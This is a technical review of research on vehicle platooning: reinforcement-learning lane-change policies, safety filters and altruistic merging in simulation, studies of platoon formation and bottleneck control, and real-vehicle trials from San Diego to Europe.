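They call the second policy cooperative, but its penalty of 8 per lane change means that cars hardly ever change lanes for their own speed. Their discount factor is 0.9, so a permanent gain in speed is worth ten times its value per step, and the speed term varies by only 1 between the lowest and highest speeds. A lane change that doesn't improve the total flow therefore increases a car's total reward only if the car gains more than 80 percent of that range. The penalty helped in a traffic jam, where no lane was much faster. On a quiet road it would keep a car behind a truck, and it would also discourage a car from moving over to join a platoon.

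A search for the lane-change penalty that gave the highest average speed produced larger values in heavy traffic and on roads with fewer lanes, but no simple rule that fitted all conditions. A single fixed penalty will therefore cause needless lane changes on some roads and leave cars blocked on others.

Reward terms for comfort and headway also have side effects. Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for harsh acceleration and for changing lanes, and the average deviation in acceleration fell from 0.58 to 0.24 m/s². But their term for a safe headway is 4 log(*d*/(*vt*)), where *d* is the distance to the car ahead, *v* the speed and *t* a threshold time, and the published formula has no upper limit. Doubling the distance adds at least 1.2 to the reward at every step, while going from the lowest to the highest speed adds only 1. A car can therefore get a higher reward by dropping far behind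 than by keeping up. This matters little on a 520 m road, but in a platooning experiment cars would learn to avoid platoons.

### Safety filters and merge arbitration

The learned policy in Mu and colleagues' simulation doesn't control the cars alone. Each lane change it requests has to pass three rules:

- The time-to-collision with vehicles in the new lane must exceed 2.5 seconds.
- If two CAVs request the same gap in the same second, the one further ahead gets it and the other has to wait for the next decision. Mu and colleagues call this rule a merge arbiter.
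- The lane change must be worthwhile. It must bring the CAV next to a connected vehicle within reach, or clearly improve its speed or gap.

The learned policies had no collisions in 100 runs at each penetration rate, while MOBIL had collisions in up to 2 percent of runs. This does not show that learning is safer. The greedy rule also had to pass the time-to-collision check and the arbiter, whereas MOBIL only limited how hard the car behind would have to brake. Mu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to conflicts during lane changes, which the arbiter and the check are meant to prevent. A fair comparison would have added both to MOBIL. Two collisions in 100 runs would also be too few to tell the methods apart.

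The worthwhileness rule also explains part of the low number of lane changes. The default policy made 1.95 lane changes per CAV in the runs without the rule, which produced the table of weights above, and 1.5 with it.

A time-to-collision check is much weaker than the safe-gap formula. Suppose a car doing 20 m/s wants to pull out in front of one doing 22 m/s. A check with a 2.5-second threshold allows this with a gap of just over 5 m. If the rear car needs 1 second to react and both can brake at 6 m/s², the safe-gap formula requires 29 m. If both drive at the same speed, time-to-collision is infinite and the check allows any gap, however short. The check worked in a simulation where speeds were similar and there were no scheduled emergency stops.

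The merge arbiter prevents two cars from moving into the same gap from opposite sides, because a single program handles all requests in a fixed order. On a real road, the cars would have to agree on that order by radio within a second, and human drivers would still not take part.

### Egoistic and altruistic cars at a merge

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, studied a higher-stakes conflict in which a car on a ramp has to merge into a highway carrying both automated and human-driven cars. The automated cars' reward combines their own progress with that of other vehicles, weighted by a social value orientation angle. A successful merge earns them a bonus that outweighs the other parts of the reward by a factor of about ten.

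The four automated cars learned in turns, with the others' policies frozen. The researchers deliberately chose starting positions in which no automated car could open the gap alone. They then ran 2,000 test runs:

| Automated cars, with a human driver merging | Failed merges | Runs with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one is altruistic | 74.4% | 74.5% | 269 m |
| All are altruistic | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334 m |

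When all automated cars were egoistic, most merges by human drivers failed. When the merging car was also automated, it took more risks, but more than a third of its merges still failed.

In one run with altruistic cars, the car nearest the ramp slowed down, held back the traffic behind it and moved left to open a space. The automated cars ahead sped up to make more room. After the merge, the first car found a slower human driver in its new lane and moved back to the right. Nobody had programmed this sequence. On average, both human-driven and automated cars travelled further than they did with egoistic cars, although some had to slow down for the merging car.

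The crash figures mostly measure how often the cars on the highway made room for merging cars. No car in this simulator can stop, so a driver who fails to merge hits the barrier at the end of the ramp, which is why failed merges and crashes are almost equally common. On a real ramp, most drivers would brake and wait, which wastes time but rarely causes a collision.

Toghi and colleagues also trained policies at many angles from 0° (fully selfish) to 90° (fully altruistic), and an intermediate angle produced the fewest crashes and failed merges. But the altruism depends on the reward, as the platooning did. The cars make room because the designers attached a large bonus to a successful merge, and they would have learned to keep the gap closed if the designers had given the bonus for that instead.

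In a follow-up, *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, the same group (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) added a safety filter. It simulates a few steps ahead for each action the car chooses and calculates the time-to-collision with every nearby vehicle. If any of these times is too short, the filter removes the action, and the car takes the remaining action with the highest learned value. The car does not always take the safest action, because it would then barely move in dense traffic.

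If a filter replaces a dangerous action without recording it in the training data, the policy doesn't learn to avoid that action and keeps proposing it. Valiente and colleagues therefore record every blocked action with a penalty, as if it had ended the run.

They compared several designs among simulated human drivers of three types. The figures are the percentage of runs with a crash:

| Design | Aggressive drivers | Moderate drivers | Conservative drivers |
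|---|---|---|---|
| Toghi and colleagues' method | 21.3 | 12.7 | 1.6 |
| Newer network without the filter | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Newer network with the filter | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The same, but only one car is altruistic | 24.1 | 17.4 | 2.3 |

The filter removed most of the crashes that remained after the network had improved. It did not help when only one car was altruistic, because it can stop a car from doing something dangerous but can't make the cars around it open a gap. The merge needed both social behaviour and the filter. As at Wang, He and Li's bottleneck, a few considerate cars among selfish ones achieved little.

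How well a policy drives also depends on the traffic it was trained in. Policies trained among conservative drivers did worst when Valiente and colleagues tested them among aggressive ones. Conservative drivers make room for a merging car themselves, so the automated cars had learned to speed up and rely on them to do so. Policies trained among moderate drivers or a mixture adapted much better. An altruistic reward therefore doesn't guarantee considerate driving, since cars may never need to be considerate in training.

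Mu and colleagues tested their policy for a similar weakness by making all human drivers up to 10 percent more or less aggressive than in training. The platoon rate, speed and capacity changed by well under 5 percent. This suggests that the policy can tolerate small errors in the driver model, but the drivers modeled by Valiente and colleagues differ far more. For example, their conservative drivers keep a time gap of 3 seconds, and their aggressive drivers keep half a second.

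### Conventions that emerge from training

Cars with the same goal can still fail to coordinate if they lack a convention, such as which of two cars moves over. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) found in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* that simulated cars can develop conventions without being rewarded for following them. Each car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, with small penalties for jerky driving and slow progress. At an intersection, the cars could see a signal with three states, but the simulator assigned no meaning to the states.

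The cars nevertheless came to use the signal as a traffic light, stopping in one state and driving in another. A car that trained alone ignored it. Cars obeyed it more often when more of them shared the road and when their sensors were worse, which the researchers simulated by deleting a random share of the distance readings. A car with perfect sensors can often get through on red by watching the others, while a car with poor sensors does better to rely on a rule that the others also follow.

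Lanes emerged in the same way. In light traffic, the cars circled through the intersection as if it were a roundabout. When eight cars trained together, they kept to the right and formed two lanes, and cars that started further left took the inner one. More sensor noise made the lanes more distinct until three quarters of the readings were missing, when the cars no longer learned to drive well.

This suggests that learned platooning policies could also develop a convention for who changes lanes, if enough vehicles train together. However, all of Pal and colleagues' cars used the same policy, so they all shared the same habits. Keeping right is no better than keeping left, and a separate group of cars could learn the opposite. If two manufacturers train their fleets separately, one fleet may learn that the car behind moves and the other that the car in front does. Two cars from different fleets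 would then both change lanes, or neither would. A published standard for which car moves would avoid this.

### What simulation cannot show

Simulations of this size can't measure how rare crashes are. After 100 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3 percent per run. Mu and colleagues' 24 vehicles together cover about 36 km per run, so 100 runs amount to about 3,600 km, which many drivers cover in a few months. A system that crashed once every 10,000 km would be far too dangerous to sell, but it would probably have passed this test.

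The simulated human drivers also follow formulas. Toghi and colleagues point out that people may drive differently around automated cars, which a model of ordinary traffic leaves out. These simulated drivers don't learn that an altruistic car always makes room, so they never start to exploit it. Valiente and colleagues include aggressive drivers that could not exist on a real road. They accelerate at up to 7 m/s² and pull out even if the car behind has to brake at 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road. A policy that copes with these drivers has passed a hard test, but it may still not cope with real ones.

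None of the experiments combines all the parts of the problem. Mu and colleagues' road has no exits, so no car ever has to leave a platoon by a certain point. Toghi and colleagues' cars have to make room at a ramp but get no reward for platooning. A car that has to weigh staying in a platoon against reaching its exit, in traffic with widely varying speeds, might behave in ways that neither simulation would reveal.

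Any simulator has quirks that a policy can learn to rely on. Mu and colleagues have published their code so that others can look for such quirks. They leave it to future work to check whether their traffic behaves like traffic in SUMO, an established traffic simulator.

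## Simulations of whole traffic streams

A traffic simulation moves every vehicle on a stretch of road forward in small time steps according to fixed rules, like those of the simulated human drivers in the learning experiments. Those experiments followed at most a few dozen vehicles, often for little more than a minute, but traffic simulations can follow thousands for hours, long enough for a queue to form and delay people who never came near a platoon. Because the rules stay fixed, a researcher can change one thing, such as the penetration rate, and rerun the simulation to see who gains and who loses.

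### How readily platoons form

Ghiro, Lo Cigno and colleagues, in *Can Platoons Form on Their Own?*, simulated 10 km of a three-lane highway where cars find partners without a central planner. Each car broadcasts its speed range and the size of its platoon. A car that receives three such messages from the same sender within 3 seconds asks to join if several conditions hold:

- The sender is at least 20 m ahead, within a set limit, and at most one lane over.
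- Their speed ranges overlap by at least 10 km/h.
- The combined platoon would not exceed a maximum size.
- The next waypoint is at least 5 km away.

The car then has about 20 seconds to reach the right lane before it gives up the attempt. Preferred speeds ranged from 100 to 130 km/h, and platoon members drove 5 m apart.

With every car equipped and 15 cars a minute entering each lane, no platoon was complete after 1 km. The share of cars in one was 53 percent after 2 km, 87 percent after 5 km and 93 percent after 10 km. Over the first 5 km, the average car therefore spent only about half the distance in a platoon, which matters for short trips.

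The next table shows the platoon rate and average platoon size after 10 km, with a search range of 200 m and at most eight cars per platoon. The last column is a rough estimate of how similar platoons would affect lane capacity in heavier traffic, if followers kept 6 m gaps and other vehicles kept 37.5 m gaps at 25 m/s. Without platoons, the lane would carry 2,120 vehicles an hour.

| Penetration rate | 5 cars a minute per lane | 25 cars a minute per lane | Ideal capacity per hour |
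|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.47 (2.3 cars) | 0.67 (2.7 cars) | 2,300 |
| 50% | 0.66 (2.6 cars) | 0.82 (3.2 cars) | 2,670 |
| 75% | 0.78 (2.8 cars) | 0.87 (3.7 cars) | 3,270 |
| 100% | 0.85 (3.2 cars) | 0.88 (4.3 cars) | 4,230 |

(The caption of the published table gives 15 cars a minute for all these results, while its headings give 5 and 25. The paper reports different results for 15 elsewhere, so the headings are probably right.)

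Capacity rises slowly at first because only followers save road space. When 25 percent of cars have the equipment, about one vehicle in ten is a follower and capacity grows by 8 percent. When all cars have it, capacity doubles.

Cars have few potential partners within range in light traffic and many in heavy traffic, but in heavy traffic other cars get in the way. As traffic grew, the number of successful joins hardly changed while the number of abandoned attempts rose. At a penetration rate of 25 percent, the platoon rate was nearly 0.8 with 15 cars a minute, higher than in either column of the table.

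Raising the maximum platoon length from eight cars to 25 made little difference. The platoon rate after 10 km was still 93 percent, no platoon reached 25 cars, and most stayed below ten. The very long platoons that give the highest capacity in the ideal formula may not have time to form between ramps.

Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage*, simulated roads where few vehicles have radios. In each of 100 runs, 100 vehicles drove for 20 minutes behind lead vehicles whose speeds came mostly from recordings on US Highway 101. Half of the connected vehicles were automated and half had human drivers. When 10 percent of vehicles were connected, the automated ones used CACC 9.5 percent of the time, about the chance that the vehicle ahead has a radio.

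They tried two remedies. In the first, a car behind an unconnected vehicle uses radio data from the vehicle in front of that one. This raised the figure to 18.2 percent, close to the 19 percent chance that at least one of the two vehicles ahead is connected. The second extended the MOBIL rule to also favour lanes with a connected leader and a larger platoon. With only 6 percent of vehicles connected, it raised the figure from under 10 percent to about 35 percent. With more than 60 percent connected, however, they found that the many lane changes may disturb traffic and offset some of the gains.

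Finding a partner also takes longer than most simulations assume. GPS positions can be off by several metres, so a car has to match each radio message with a vehicle that its radar detects. Matching took 4.5 seconds on average, and the cars mistook about 6 percent of connected vehicles ahead for unconnected ones.

### Choosing a platoon by trip cost

Ghiro and colleagues' cars ask the first suitable partner they detect. Heinovski and colleagues let each car compare trip costs instead, counting both fuel and time in money. Once a minute, a car driving alone considers every vehicle and platoon within 500 m and estimates what the rest of its trip would cost if it joined at the front or the back. The estimate has three parts:

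- **Joining.** The car speeds up or slows down to an approach speed, closes the gap, and matches the platoon's speed. The approach speed differs from the platoon's by a fixed fraction, for example 15 percent.
- **Sharing the road.** The car drives at the platoon's speed until its own exit or until the last of the other members leaves. The slipstream cuts its fuel use by 11 percent at the back or 5 percent at the front.
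- **Finishing alone.** The car covers any remaining distance at its own preferred speed.

The car joins the platoon with the lowest total cost, provided that this is no higher than the cost of driving alone with ACC. If no platoon qualifies, the car stays alone and tries again a minute later. Once it has joined a platoon, it stays until its exit or until all the other cars have left.

For example, a car has 30 km to go and a preferred speed of 32 m/s (115 km/h), and its driver values time at €23 an hour. Fuel costs €1.84 a litre. The car uses 6.8 litres per 100 km at its preferred speed, 6.4 at 30 m/s and 7.2 at 34.5 m/s. A platoon 300 m ahead is driving at 30 m/s, and its last member will exit in 20 km.

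| Part of the trip | Distance | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | 2.3 km | 34.5 m/s | €0.73 |
| In the platoon | 17.7 km | 30 m/s | €5.62 |
| Finishing alone | 10 km | 32 m/s | €3.25 |
| Total with the platoon | 30 km | | €9.60 |
| Alone all the way | 30 km | 32 m/s | €9.74 |

The car joins the platoon and saves 14 cents. If it were driving at 28 m/s, the total cost would be €9.77 and the car would stay alone.

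Heinovski and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway 100 km long, with ramps every 10 km and 1,500 to 7,500 cars on the road at once. Each car travelled 50 km, and every car could platoon. They used German wages to estimate the value of an hour of a driver's time, with a median of about €23, and assumed that drivers who value their time more prefer higher speeds, from 80 to 200 km/h. They compared the algorithm with ACC alone and with similarity matching, in which a car joins the partner closest to it in preferred speed and position, provided their speeds differ by at most 20 percent.

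The cost-based algorithm cut trip costs by up to 13 percent compared with ACC and by up to 6 percent compared with similarity matching. Similarity matching usually burned less fuel because it led cars to drive more slowly. In the densest traffic, similarity matching left drivers with the highest value of time worse off than ACC did, because hardly anyone shared their preferred speed and they had to join slower platoons. The cost-based algorithm let these drivers stay alone when no platoon was worth joining.

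Some of the gain over ACC may not come from platooning. Cars using the cost-based algorithm often drove faster than their preferred speed, while ACC cars never did. In the example above, driving alone at 36 m/s would cost the driver only €9.46, even if the car used 7.5 litres per 100 km, so the preferred speed is not the cheapest. The gain would be smaller if ACC cars could also choose their cheapest speed.

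Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found a sharper split by value of time when they planned the route of one automated car on a two-lane highway. The fuel saved by platooning outweighed the time saved by changing lanes when the value of time was low, but the car did better outside a platoon when it was high. Half of the other vehicles in their traffic could not platoon, so a fast driver had fewer suitable partners than on Heinovski and colleagues' road.

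### When traffic is too dense to join

In *Sequential Synchronization Control Scheme for Freeway Truck Platooning Formation*, Du, Washburn and Narasimhan (2024) simulated a straight three-lane freeway 16 km long. A quarter of the vehicles were large trucks, and half of these were candidates for platooning. Their controller moves a joining truck as if springs connected it to the truck it is meant to follow, to its neighbours, and to the average traffic further ahead and behind.

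The springs to distant traffic helped platoons form. With 1,500 vehicles an hour entering the road, 15 platoons formed in 10 minutes with the best setting. Only 8 formed when the controller ignored distant traffic, and half of those formed when a truck caught up with another in the same lane. A truck that reacted only to its neighbours slowed down with them, found no gap and held up the vehicles behind it.

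They then raised the flow to 5,400 vehicles an hour. Platoons formed faster as traffic grew, up to grade C on the US Highway Capacity Manual's scale from A (free flow) to F (breakdown), or about 14.5 vehicles per km in each lane. Above that density, trucks could rarely change lanes, few platoons formed, and the flow around a joining truck fell well below the average.

A truck that drives 4 m/s slower than its lane for a minute while it looks for a gap falls 240 m behind. About three vehicles catch up with it if there are 12 per km behind it, and about seven if there are 28 per km, when they also have less room to pass. Du and colleagues measured how platoons form and how traffic flows around the joining truck, but not travel times. Their limit therefore applies to joining, and a platoon that formed earlier might still be worth keeping in denser traffic.

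Heinovski and colleagues found savings at up to 25 cars per km in each lane, far above Du and colleagues' limit. But all the cars in Heinovski's simulation could platoon, compared with one vehicle in eight in Du's, so a joining car more often had another car nearby that could platoon. Heinovski's algorithm also ignores interference from other traffic when it estimates the cost of joining, and the simulator simplifies the manoeuvre. Ghiro and colleagues found that when 25 percent of vehicles could platoon, heavier traffic eventually lowered the platoon rate. This suggests that Du's limit is closer to what early users would experience.

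### Platoons beside ramps and exits

A platoon can also obstruct drivers outside it. Suppose the 104 m platoon from the capacity example passes an entry ramp at 25 m/s, and a driver on the ramp is level with its first car. If the driver slows to 20 m/s to pull in behind the platoon, the platoon takes 21 seconds to pass. The driver covers 416 m in that time, so a 250 m acceleration lane would be too short. A three-car platoon is 27 m long and would pass in 5 seconds, while the driver covers about 110 m.

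The same problem occurs at exits. At those speeds, a driver in the middle lane, level with the front of a 200 m platoon in the right lane, needs 40 seconds and 800 m to drop behind it. A driver who notices the exit with less than 800 m to go has to brake hard, overtake the whole platoon, force a way in or miss the exit.

These are calculations, because the simulations of platoon formation mostly leave out ramps. Ghiro and colleagues simulate a road without ramps, and Heinovski and colleagues place each car directly on the highway at its preferred speed and remove it at its exit. Ghiro and colleagues do note that a platoon of 22 cars would block about 200 m of road, so they report few results for very long platoons.

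Platoons can make room for merging cars by splitting before a ramp. With radio and the unequal brakes of the earlier example, a merging car needs a gap of about 31 m at 25 m/s. Opening this gap at a relative speed of 2 m/s takes 12.5 seconds, so the platoon has to begin more than 300 m before the merging point. If ten-car platoons split once at every ramp, with 60 m between platoons, the ideal capacity of the lane falls by 13 percent, or by only 5 percent if a merging car fills every gap. Capacity falls less if platoons split only when a car is coming, but they then need to know about the car in time, and they get no message from it if it has a human driver.

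### Lane changes for one car, for two and for everyone

A car on the highway can make room for a merging car by changing lanes instead of opening a gap. Ladino and Wang (2021), in *Game theoretic lane change strategy for cooperative vehicles under perfect information*, use a computer to choose between these options and plan the movements of both cars. Each car has a penalty that rises when it departs from its preferred speed or lane, drives at a different speed from the car ahead, changes speed, or changes lanes. The merging car's penalty also rises as it nears the end of its lane. The computer looks for the plan with the lowest combined penalty over the next few seconds and rejects any plan that breaks the minimum spacing.

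Whether this is the best plan depends on whose costs count. The following costs, in cents, are made up for illustration:

| Choice of the highway car | Cost to itself | Cost to the merging car | Cost to the traffic behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its speed and lane | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Move to the left lane | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Slow down and open a gap | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A highway car that considers only its own cost stays where it is. If it considers the cost to both cars, it moves left, for a joint cost of 1 cent instead of 3. But moving left forces a stream of fast cars in that lane to brake. When the costs to all cars are included, slowing down is best, with a total of 6 cents instead of 9. If the left lane were empty, moving left would be best for the two cars and for traffic as a whole.

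A controller needs more information when it takes more road users into account. Ladino and Wang assume that both cars share all relevant information. To account for the whole road, a controller can use averages instead, as Du and colleagues do for the speed and density of distant traffic. In their simulation, this also helped the truck being controlled, so taking other traffic into account does not always put a vehicle at a disadvantage.

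### Holding platoons back before a bottleneck

Several platoons that arrive together can overload a bottleneck, even if each one merges smoothly. In *Probe-and-Release Coordination of Platoons at Highway Bottlenecks with Unknown Parameters* (2025), Gao, Xiong and colleagues simulated an interchange in Los Angeles where two lanes of one highway and five of another merge into six. Half of the vehicles were CAVs. In their model, up to 14 vehicles can leave the merge every 10 seconds if no more than about 17 are waiting there. If more are waiting, traffic breaks down and only about 10.5 can leave.

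The merge can handle 12 vehicles arriving every 10 seconds. But if two platoons arrive at once and push the number waiting above 17, only 10.5 vehicles leave every 10 seconds, and the queue grows by nine vehicles a minute until fewer arrive. Delaying one of the platoons by 10 or 20 seconds could prevent this.

Gao and colleagues' controller does this by setting speeds. A platoon normally drives the last 1,680 m at 25 m/s. The controller might slow it to 18.7 m/s, which delays its arrival by about 20 seconds, and then speed it up if room appears sooner. All the vehicles it holds back use the same lane, so they don't block the others. The controller isn't given the limits of the merge beforehand, so it finds them by sending different numbers of vehicles through. Sometimes it sends enough to cause a breakdown, and then it clears the queue.

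With Gao and colleagues' controller, the average trip through the simulated section took 126 seconds, compared with 121 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The controller needed about 30 samples to reach this result and the learned policy about 60,000. Without coordination, a dense queue quickly built up before the merge. Even the coordinated traffic was slow, since free-flowing traffic would cover the distance in 67 seconds. The average demand was only 7.2 vehicles per 10 seconds. By their theorem, the queue would have stayed bounded at that demand even without coordination, so in this test holding platoons back only shortened it.

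The platoons are delayed, while ordinary drivers keep their speed and benefit from the shorter queue. Like the altruistic vehicles at Wang, He and Li's bottleneck, the platoons act for the benefit of others, and a platoon that sought only its own advantage would ignore the instruction.

### Spreading automated vehicles out

Li, Wang and Zheng (2020), in *Cooperative Formation of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic Flow*, question whether automated vehicles should platoon while most drivers are human. Human drivers tend to amplify braking disturbances. If eight of 40 vehicles are automated, spacing them evenly leaves only four human drivers between one and the next, while grouping them in a platoon leaves all 32 human drivers in a row. If each human driver makes a swing in speed 5 percent larger, four in a row enlarge it by 22 percent, and 32 in a row make it almost five times as large.

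Researchers compared arrangements of automated vehicles on a single-lane ring road, where a disturbance can keep circulating. A central controller drove two or four of the twelve vehicles, and the researchers searched for the arrangement that kept all twelve closest to a steady speed and spacing with the least control effort. The best arrangement was nearly always either an even spread or a single platoon, and when one was best, the other was usually the worst.

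Whether a platoon or an even spread of automated vehicles worked better depended on the human drivers and on the objective. Platoons did better when the simulated drivers damped disturbances well, and an even spread did better when they damped them poorly. With two automated vehicles, an even spread was best for 37 percent of the driver types tested when the objective gave heavy weight to control effort, and for 93 percent when it gave heavy weight to smooth traffic. In a more detailed simulation with eight automated vehicles among 40, one vehicle braked suddenly. The platoon absorbed the disturbance quickly if the braking vehicle was just ahead of it, but the even spread did better for most other positions of the braking vehicle.

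The main objection to this comparison is that it leaves out two purposes of platoons, fitting more vehicles on the road and saving fuel through slipstreaming. Li and colleagues measure how well traffic recovers from disturbances, and the average spacing on their ring is 20 m whatever the arrangement. If eight of 40 vehicles were automated, gathering them into one platoon would increase the ideal capacity of a lane by 15 percent, using the gaps from the capacity estimates above. Spreading them out would add nothing, because none of them would follow another. Four evenly spaced pairs would add 8 percent, about half as much, with only eight human drivers between one pair and the next.

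Li and colleagues don't recommend that vehicles change lanes to spread out either, because they suspect that frequent rearrangement would disturb traffic. They suggest that automated vehicles keep their existing order and cooperate from there. This needs radio links and central control over a long stretch of road, which they identify as a limitation.

### Modelling choices behind the results

Whether lane changes for platooning are worthwhile at high penetration rates depends partly on the gap between cars in a platoon. Mu and colleagues' cars had the same target time headway, 1.2 seconds, in and out of platoons, so platooning smoothed traffic but freed no road space to offset the disturbance from lane changes. Heinovski and colleagues simulated platoons with gaps of 5 m, so each car that joined one made room for others. Those cars also stayed in the platoon they chose, while Mu and colleagues'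 cars looked for a new lane whenever the vehicle directly ahead had no radio.

The behaviour of human drivers matters just as much. In Mu and colleagues' simulation, human drivers never change lanes, so they neither cut into a platoon nor move aside for it. In Li and colleagues' simulation, they cannot change lanes because the road has only one. Heinovski and colleagues' platooning runs include no human drivers. Each choice removes some of the interference that a real platoon would meet. Du and colleagues, who included human drivers on several lanes, reported the clearest limit on when platoons can form.

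Researchers can't yet settle these differences with recorded traffic data. They can fit a car-following formula to ordinary highway data, but Heinovski and colleagues point out that platoons and their manoeuvres create traffic conditions that such data don't contain. All of these models therefore still rely on assumptions about how drivers behave beside a platoon or when one blocks their exit.

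## Tests with real vehicles on tracks and public roads

Tests with real vehicles show the effects of brakes, radios, hills and drivers in the next lane, which simulations have to make assumptions about. They are expensive, so most involve only two to eight vehicles and provide little evidence about rare events.

### Demonstrations from San Diego to Barcelona

The eight Buicks of the 1997 demonstration drove on 12 km of Interstate 15, in two lanes separated from ordinary traffic. Magnets in the road guided the steering, and radar measured the gaps. *Design and Experimental Implementation of Longitudinal Control for a Platoon* (Rajamani, Choi and colleagues, 2000) reports that the platoon carried more than a thousand visitors over three weeks, at 97 km/h. The gaps ahead of the last three cars stayed within 0.2 m of the 6.5 m target throughout the run, including hills and the final stop. Errors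 that grow from car to car would be largest at the back, so this is good evidence of string stability in normal driving.

When the second car left the platoon in one recorded run, it and the car behind it took about 40 seconds to widen their gaps to 13.5 m. They needed the extra room because both stopped using radar to hold their distance during the lane change. The leader allowed only one departure at a time. Cars with unequal brakes can collide hard at a gap of 13.5 m, but these cars were all the same model and none had to brake hard. No ordinary traffic competed with them for space in the next lane.

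The platoon was one of seven scenarios at the event. *The 1997 Automated Highway Free Agent Demonstration* mentions other scenarios that mixed automated and manually driven vehicles.

SARTRE (Safe Road Trains for the Environment), a European project that began in 2009, tested platoons in ordinary traffic. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, a professional driver drove the lead truck by hand, and a second truck and three cars followed automatically. ABI Research's *Successful Platooning in Spain* (2012) reports that the platoon drove over 200 km on a public motorway near Barcelona, at about 85 km/h with gaps of 6 m. FleetOwner's *Volvo calls European road train project a success* (2012) reports that by September the cars were following at 4 m and about 90 km/h. The project manager said that the technology had caused no problems among other road users, but this was the developers'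 own assessment of a short test. SARTRE also built a service to help drivers find a platoon but never fully integrated it into the vehicles, so the project tested following much more thoroughly than joining.

In SARTRE, all the cars came from Volvo. ENSEMBLE, an EU project that began in 2018, aimed to let trucks of different brands platoon together. Its partners spent a year on a common specification and then built it into their own trucks (ENSEMBLE, 2022). On 23 September 2021, seven trucks from DAF, Daimler, Iveco, MAN, Renault, Scania and Volvo drove near Barcelona as one platoon, according to ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology. Connected Automated Driving's *Platooning becomes a reality in Europe* concludes from the track and road tests that the platooning function is technically feasible.

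The function was far less ambitious than SARTRE's. It kept a time gap of 1.4 to 1.6 seconds, or about 33 m at 80 km/h, which ordinary truck ACC can also maintain. At that spacing, seven trucks take up more than 300 m of road, and a car can fit into every gap.

### Truck trials in ordinary motorway traffic

The truck maker MAN and the logistics company DB Schenker ran two linked trucks between Nuremberg and Munich for seven months in the EDDI project. Schenker's professional drivers drove about 35,000 km with 15 to 21 m between the trucks, according to Fleet.ie's *Platooning in the logistics industry*. Transport Journal's *Platooning works better than expected* (2019) reports that the system ran smoothly 98 percent of the time and that drivers had to intervene once every 2,000 km. The partners also said, in MAN Truck & Bus' *Platooning in the logistics industry*, that truck platoons could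 reduce congestion, but a trial with two trucks can't test that.

Britain's first trial, HelmUK, used three DAF trucks on the M5 and M6 motorways. National Highways' *HelmUK final report* (2022) covers 58 days on the road and more than 12,000 miles (19,000 km). The drivers steered, and CACC kept a time gap of 0.8 seconds, or 19 m at 53 mph. Software adjusted the gaps to the weight of each truck, so a heavy truck could safely follow one with better brakes. The trucks platooned only in the left-hand lane. They separated before about nine out of ten junctions, which the safety assessment had judged unsuitable for platooning.

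In the summer of 2022, the Dutch research organisation TNO drove two DAF trucks between Rotterdam and Venlo on 20 days, covering about 5,300 km. *Final evaluation report on vehicle data* (Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues, 2023) compares manual driving, ACC at time gaps of 1.5 to 2 seconds, and CACC at 1 and 1.5 seconds. Four specially trained drivers steered by hand and kept to the 80 km/h limit, although trucks on Dutch motorways typically drive at about 90.

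These trucks had much more trouble staying linked than we would expect from EDDI's figures. The median CACC phase lasted 31 seconds, compared with 4.6 minutes for ACC. If phases shorter than a minute are excluded as failed attempts, the medians are 3.4 minutes for CACC and 7.3 for ACC. Hogema and colleagues could not classify the cause of 59 percent of the CACC interruptions. In 16 percent, the interruption followed a cut-in, and 15 percent happened because the driver did not respond within 5 seconds to a sound checking that they were alert. The drivers noticed that CACC often dropped out beside large roadside barriers, possibly because of radar reflections.

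EDDI's main figure is the number of times a driver had to act, while the Dutch figures include every time the link ended, even when this was harmless. A platoon whose link often ends safely may need few interventions and still save little fuel.

### How real cars pass on a disturbance

Milanés and Shladover (2014) compared ACC and CACC by driving four production cars in a line, first with the manufacturer's ACC and then with a CACC controller they had added (*Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data*). Each car enlarged the speed changes of the car ahead when using ACC, but with CACC the cars followed smoothly at shorter gaps, as string stability theory predicts.

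For *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2021) tested seven 2018 models from two makes. They drove more than 1,200 miles behind a lead car and fitted a car-following formula to each model. All seven were string unstable. They checked this with a line of cars of one model at 35 mph. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, the last car slowed by 25 mph, and its ACC then switched itself off.

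ACC cars on sale at that time therefore made stop-and-go traffic worse when they followed one another, even though each seemed to its driver to work well. The tests covered seven models that are now eight years old, and software can change the controller's behaviour. The result still matters for platooning because a CACC car falls back on ACC whenever it loses its radio link.

Radio communication alone doesn't guarantee smooth driving. In the Dutch trial, the first truck's speed typically varied by 0.15 km/h on an open road, while the speed of the truck following it under ACC or CACC varied by about 0.38 km/h. The controller held the time gap almost perfectly, but did so by constantly making small speed corrections. With only two trucks, Hogema and colleagues could not measure whether a third truck's speed would have varied even more.

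### Fuel saved by position and gap

When one vehicle closely follows another, the high-pressure air in front of the follower pushes on the rear of the vehicle ahead, which saves that vehicle a little fuel. In *Impact of Mixed Traffic on the Energy Savings of a Truck Platoon*, McAuliffe, Raeesi and colleagues (2020) explain that for trucks this push fades at gaps beyond 20 to 30 m, while the follower still benefits at much longer distances.

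Michaelian and Browand (2000), in *Field Experiments Demonstrate Fuel Savings for Close-Following*, measured both effects with the San Diego Buicks. In July 1999, PATH engineers drove platoons of two, three and four cars at 97 km/h, with gaps of 3 to 6 m, on a 2.4 km stretch of the same separated lanes. The engine computer recorded how long each fuel injector stayed open, which gives the fuel use at every moment. The stretch rises by 12 m, and a car used about 25 percent more fuel uphill than on the way back, so Michaelian and Browand averaged over round trips. With this averaging, repeated runs by a single car agreed to within about 1 percent.

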